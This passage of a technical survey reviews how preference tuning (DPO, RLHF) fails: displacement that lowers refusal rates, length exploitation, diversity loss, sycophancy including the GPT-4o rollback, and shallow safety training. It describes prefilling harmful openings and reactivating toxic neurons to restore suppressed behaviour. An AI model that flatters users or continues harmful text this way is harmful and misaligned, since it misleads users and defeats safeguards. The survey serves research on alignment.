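Suppose each list has just one number, which measures negativity: 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves it in the direction of their difference, 1 − 2 = −1, which is toward affirmative answers. A step of size 1 lowers the score of "Never" by 2, lowers that of "No" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 1.

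For longer answers, the team derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher a group's CHES score, the more the chosen answers' probability fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Counting how many edits separate the two answers did not predict displacement.

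Safety training with DPO can make models refuse unsafe prompts less often. Razin and colleagues had two chat models answer each unsafe prompt twice, marked refusals as preferred, and trained the models on these pairs with DPO. For more than 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals, so the training often made one refusal less likely relative to another. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

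Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less. However, the filter discards most of the data, and it stopped working when the team kept more than about 15% of the pairs. Removing pairs of two refusals by hand would not have been enough, because training only on pairs of two harmful answers also lowered refusal rates.

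Displacement is often harmless in general chat training. Rafailov and colleagues argue that some of it is unavoidable when the reference model has already been trained on the chosen answers with SFT. If those answers are typical of what the reference model writes, their average log-ratio is minus the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, which starts at zero and cannot rise above it. In their experiments, win rates improved at first as the chosen answers became less likely, and fell only after further training.

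Developers can also change the loss to limit displacement:

- **Treat the two outputs separately.** SPPO, APO-zero and NCA do this for text and speech. *ACPO* (2026) does it for models that read images, by placing most of the training pressure on the rejected answer. In its comparison, DPO's implicit reward for the chosen answer fell late in training to about +2. A positive value means that the answer was still more likely than under the reference model, so this was a partial reversal of an earlier gain and not displacement in Razin and colleagues' sense.
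- **Change the divergence.** *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proves that resisting displacement requires a penalty function $f(u)$ whose minimum is at $u = 1$ or above, where $u$ is the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability. The function behind the KL penalty, $u \log u$, has its minimum at about 0.37. The paper's own method, SquaredPO, performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks and deteriorated less with long training. The condition is necessary but may not be sufficient.
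- **Control the total probability.** *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to implicit rewards that do not account for unseen answers, and adds a regularizer that mainly corrects very unlikely tokens.
- **Train on difficult pairs differently.** *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* keeps these pairs and uses a curriculum. Its method, MixDPO, beat both DPO with an SFT term and DPOP, another modified loss, when training Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback.

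This failure mainly affects direct methods trained on fixed pairs. In RLHF, the policy generates new answers during training, so if "Yes" becomes more likely, the reward model soon scores it, and a low score can make it less likely again.

### Length exploitation

Labelers and AI judges often favor long answers, and both RLHF and direct methods can learn this bias. DPO can learn it easily because it sums log-ratios over tokens, so small changes per token add up over a long answer.

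R-DPO's developers found that DPO's answers kept getting longer after their quality had stopped improving. Rafailov and colleagues found that length alone predicted the implicit reward of a model's own summaries better for small models than for large ones, and better when a larger $\beta$ kept the policy closer to the reference model. They suggest that a policy with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference model, learns the simplest pattern in the data first. If so, a strong KL penalty could worsen this length bias while reducing other kinds of over-optimization.

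R-DPO's length penalty and length normalization both make answers shorter, but neither corrects the reward. With R-DPO's penalty, a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate still rose and then fell, and at small KL distances it was lower than with ordinary DPO. The policy was evidently exploiting other features.

### Loss of diversity

A preference-tuned model often gives similar answers each time someone asks the same question. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), Slocum and colleagues trace this to the objective that RLHF and DPO share. If judges prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, the best policy has

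$$\frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose responses A and B differ only by a synonym, judges choose A 52% of the time, and the reference model uses each equally often. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy uses A 69% of the time. With $\beta = 0.01$, it uses A 99.97% of the time. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, so a negligible preference can nearly eliminate a word. The same formula suppresses minority preferences.

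Reinforcement learning can make a policy's answers less diverse even when those answers earn the same reward. Suppose a policy gives one correct answer 60% of the time, another 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. The first correct answer gets six times as much reinforcement as the second because it is sampled six times as often, so the gap between them widens. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects this by scaling rewards by the inverse of each outcome's probability. At the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, equally rewarded answers keep their original ratio, but a real training run may never reach that optimum.

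Experiments confirm that diversity falls, but preference tuning isn't always the cause. Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that PPO made summaries more alike, both for the same text and across different texts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed Olmo 3 models through their training stages and found that diversity fell most at SFT in some and at DPO in others. SFT doesn't always reduce diversity, either. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), models can start out more or less varied than the human text they should match, and SFT can correct both problems.

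Losing some variety does no harm, because a model's outputs can differ by being wrong in different ways. Shypula and colleagues found in 2025 that preference-tuned models produced more diverse outputs than other models when only high-quality outputs were counted. Losing variety does the most harm when a user wants several different ideas or when a program can check many attempts at a problem.

*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes two remedies for the loss of diversity in language models. DivPO takes diversity into account when choosing the preferred answers, and some versions of DPO let two good answers tie. Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two parts so that developers can control diversity separately from closeness to the reference model. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling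 Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Chen, Hu and colleagues, addresses a similar loss in image generators.

### Loss of other abilities

Both RLHF and direct methods can weaken skills a model already had, a loss researchers often call the alignment tax. InstructGPT got worse at reading comprehension during PPO, and a Mistral model got worse at math during iterative DPO. Preference data for a chat assistant may contain little translation or advanced math, so training on it does little to preserve those skills directly. The KL penalty helps only indirectly, because it compares the policy with the reference model on the prompts used for tuning.

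The size of the loss varies greatly. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, tuned three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. An AI judge scored them on MT-Bench, a set of questions about writing, reasoning, math, coding and other subjects:

| Method | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned chat model | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
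| PPO | 4.94 | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| GRPO | 4.69 | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| KTO | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 |

Every method except ORPO stayed within 0.3 points of the untuned model, a difference too small to interpret with only 80 scored answers per model. ORPO lowered Llama's scores in every subject, including math, which fell from 8.25 to 2.75. Well-tuned ORPO did about as well as DPO in Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, so the drop on Llama looks more like a failed run than a general property of ORPO.

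Preference tuning can also worsen a model's calibration, the match between its confidence and how often it is right. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that pre-trained models are often well calibrated, but that RLHF can shift their probabilities toward the more likely answers. This also follows from the formula for diversity, since a small $\beta$ turns a slight preference for one answer into near certainty, whether or not that answer is correct.

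Mixing pre-training data into RLHF, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, reduces the alignment tax. SPPO's separate targets may also reduce it for direct methods, though the evidence comes from only one starting model.

### Sycophancy

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear. It may endorse a mistaken belief, drop a correct answer when the user objects, or praise a bad plan. Preference tuning is a plausible cause, because people may reward agreement when they judge answers.

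In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of sycophancy in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as whether one answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and used logistic regression to predict which answer people had chosen. The regression was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Other features being equal, people tended to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs.

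Training can amplify even a small bias of this kind. If a reward model scores agreement 0.1 points higher and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e$. A model that agreed half the time would then agree 73% of the time. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benade and Procaccia analyze how a biased reward causes this. Their correction stops the policy from agreeing with users more than the model did before, and otherwise keeps it as close as possible to the ordinary RLHF solution.

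Preference tuning failed publicly in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

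OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It then added such tests to its release process. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The incident is good evidence that user ratings can mislead a developer, though OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment.

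Later studies find a weaker bias in preference data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined HH-RLHF and two other datasets, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses after SFT and then after preference tuning:

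| Behavior | SmolLM3 3B | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Sides with the user's opinions | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference tuning raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, but the average change across all nine was about 0.3 points. The largest increase after SFT came from a different stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which raised Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions from 81.8% to 93.5%.

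Yang and colleagues conclude that pre-training and SFT are the main causes of sycophancy. That holds for the three models they studied, but all three used DPO or APO, so the study didn't test a reward model trained on human votes. Olmo 3's preference pairs matched a strong model's answer with a weak model's and involved no human judgments. SFT data can also include answers from other chat assistants, which may have become sycophantic through their own preference tuning. Sycophancy can therefore arise with RLHF or direct methods, but the risk depends more on the data and rewards than on the algorithm.

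### Behavior that training bypasses

A model that stops producing toxic text may still be able to produce it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studied this in GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. The model's layers contain thousands of neurons, each with a "key" and a "value". When the model's hidden state matches a neuron's key, the neuron activates and adds its value to the hidden state, which makes certain words more likely. The team found neurons whose values made insults and obscenities more likely.

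Lee and colleagues then ran DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and nontoxic continuations, which cut the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic neurons' keys and values hardly changed. Many tiny changes elsewhere in the network had shifted the hidden state so that it matched those keys less closely, and the neurons activated less. The researchers brought the toxic behavior back by making these neurons easier to activate.

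Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They took each untuned model and set only the toxic neurons' activations to their post-DPO levels. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2% in Gemma 2 2B. Most of the effect came from small shifts across many neurons, including ones that work against toxicity. Adjusting four broad groups of neurons reproduced 85% of DPO's effect in Llama and at least 94% in the other models.

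The results from the larger models therefore contradict the idea that DPO works mainly by suppressing a few toxic neurons. They still support the broader finding that DPO leaves the components that produce toxic text in place, because the neurons' values barely changed in any of the four models.

Safety training can also be shallow in that it mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. Qi and colleagues found this in the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma (*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, 2024). A model may reliably begin with a refusal, yet continue a harmful answer if someone else supplies the opening words. Llama 2's chat models had gone through RLHF, so this weakness isn't limited to DPO.

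Safety training can affect more than the start of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that ordinary training reduced the log-probability of tokens 20 to 100 of an unsafe response by an average of 3.3, which makes a typical token 27 times less likely. With a staged curriculum, the average reduction was 9.0, which makes a typical token 8,100 times less likely. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also found that, from the DPO stage on, the weights responsible for harmful responses became easier to separate from those behind useful abilities. This is a real internal change, but the harmful mechanism stays in the model until someone removes it.

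*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether suppressed misbehavior stays suppressed after later training. The researchers first taught models to misbehave, for example by following a planted hint to a wrong answer, and then tried to undo it. In GPT-OSS-20B, the share of correct answers that a hint could flip fell from 70.3% to 5.9% with SFT, 6.6% with GRPO, and 2.0% with their own method, PEARL. PEARL extends GRPO by starting some answers partway through a bad response, so that the model practices recovering.

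After further fine-tuning, the bad behavior returned least with PEARL in most settings, and SFT's suppression was often easy to undo. The exception was Qwen3-4B on the planted hints, where the behavior returned less with SFT after a large amount of retraining on it. The hint experiment rewarded correct answers, not preferences, but a second experiment, on broadly harmful behavior, used an AI judge's scores and showed a clearer advantage for PEARL.

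### The failures compared

| Failure | Main cause | Affects | Remedies tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimization | Explicit or implicit rewards are unreliable for outputs unlike the training data | Both RLHF and direct methods | Larger reward models, more or fresher judgments, several reward models together, early stopping, IPO's target margin |
| Likelihood displacement | The loss depends only on the gap between two outputs, which may be very similar | Mainly direct methods | Removing similar pairs, an SFT term, separate targets, a different divergence |
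| Length exploitation | Judges favor long answers, and small changes per token add up | Both | Length penalties and length normalization, which shorten answers but don't stop over-optimization |
| Loss of diversity | A small $\beta$ magnifies slight preferences, and common answers get more reinforcement | Both, and sometimes SFT | Diverse chosen answers, ties, separate control of variety, scaling rewards by inverse probability |
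| Loss of other abilities | The tuning data don't exercise those abilities, or a run becomes unstable | Both | Mixing in pre-training data, SPPO's separate targets |
| Sycophancy | Judges and users sometimes reward agreement, and earlier training already teaches it | Both, depending on the data | Release tests and a limit on added agreement are proposed, with little evidence yet on how well they work |
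| Bypassed behavior | Small changes keep the behavior from starting but leave its machinery in place | Both | Staged safety training, practice at recovering from bad openings |
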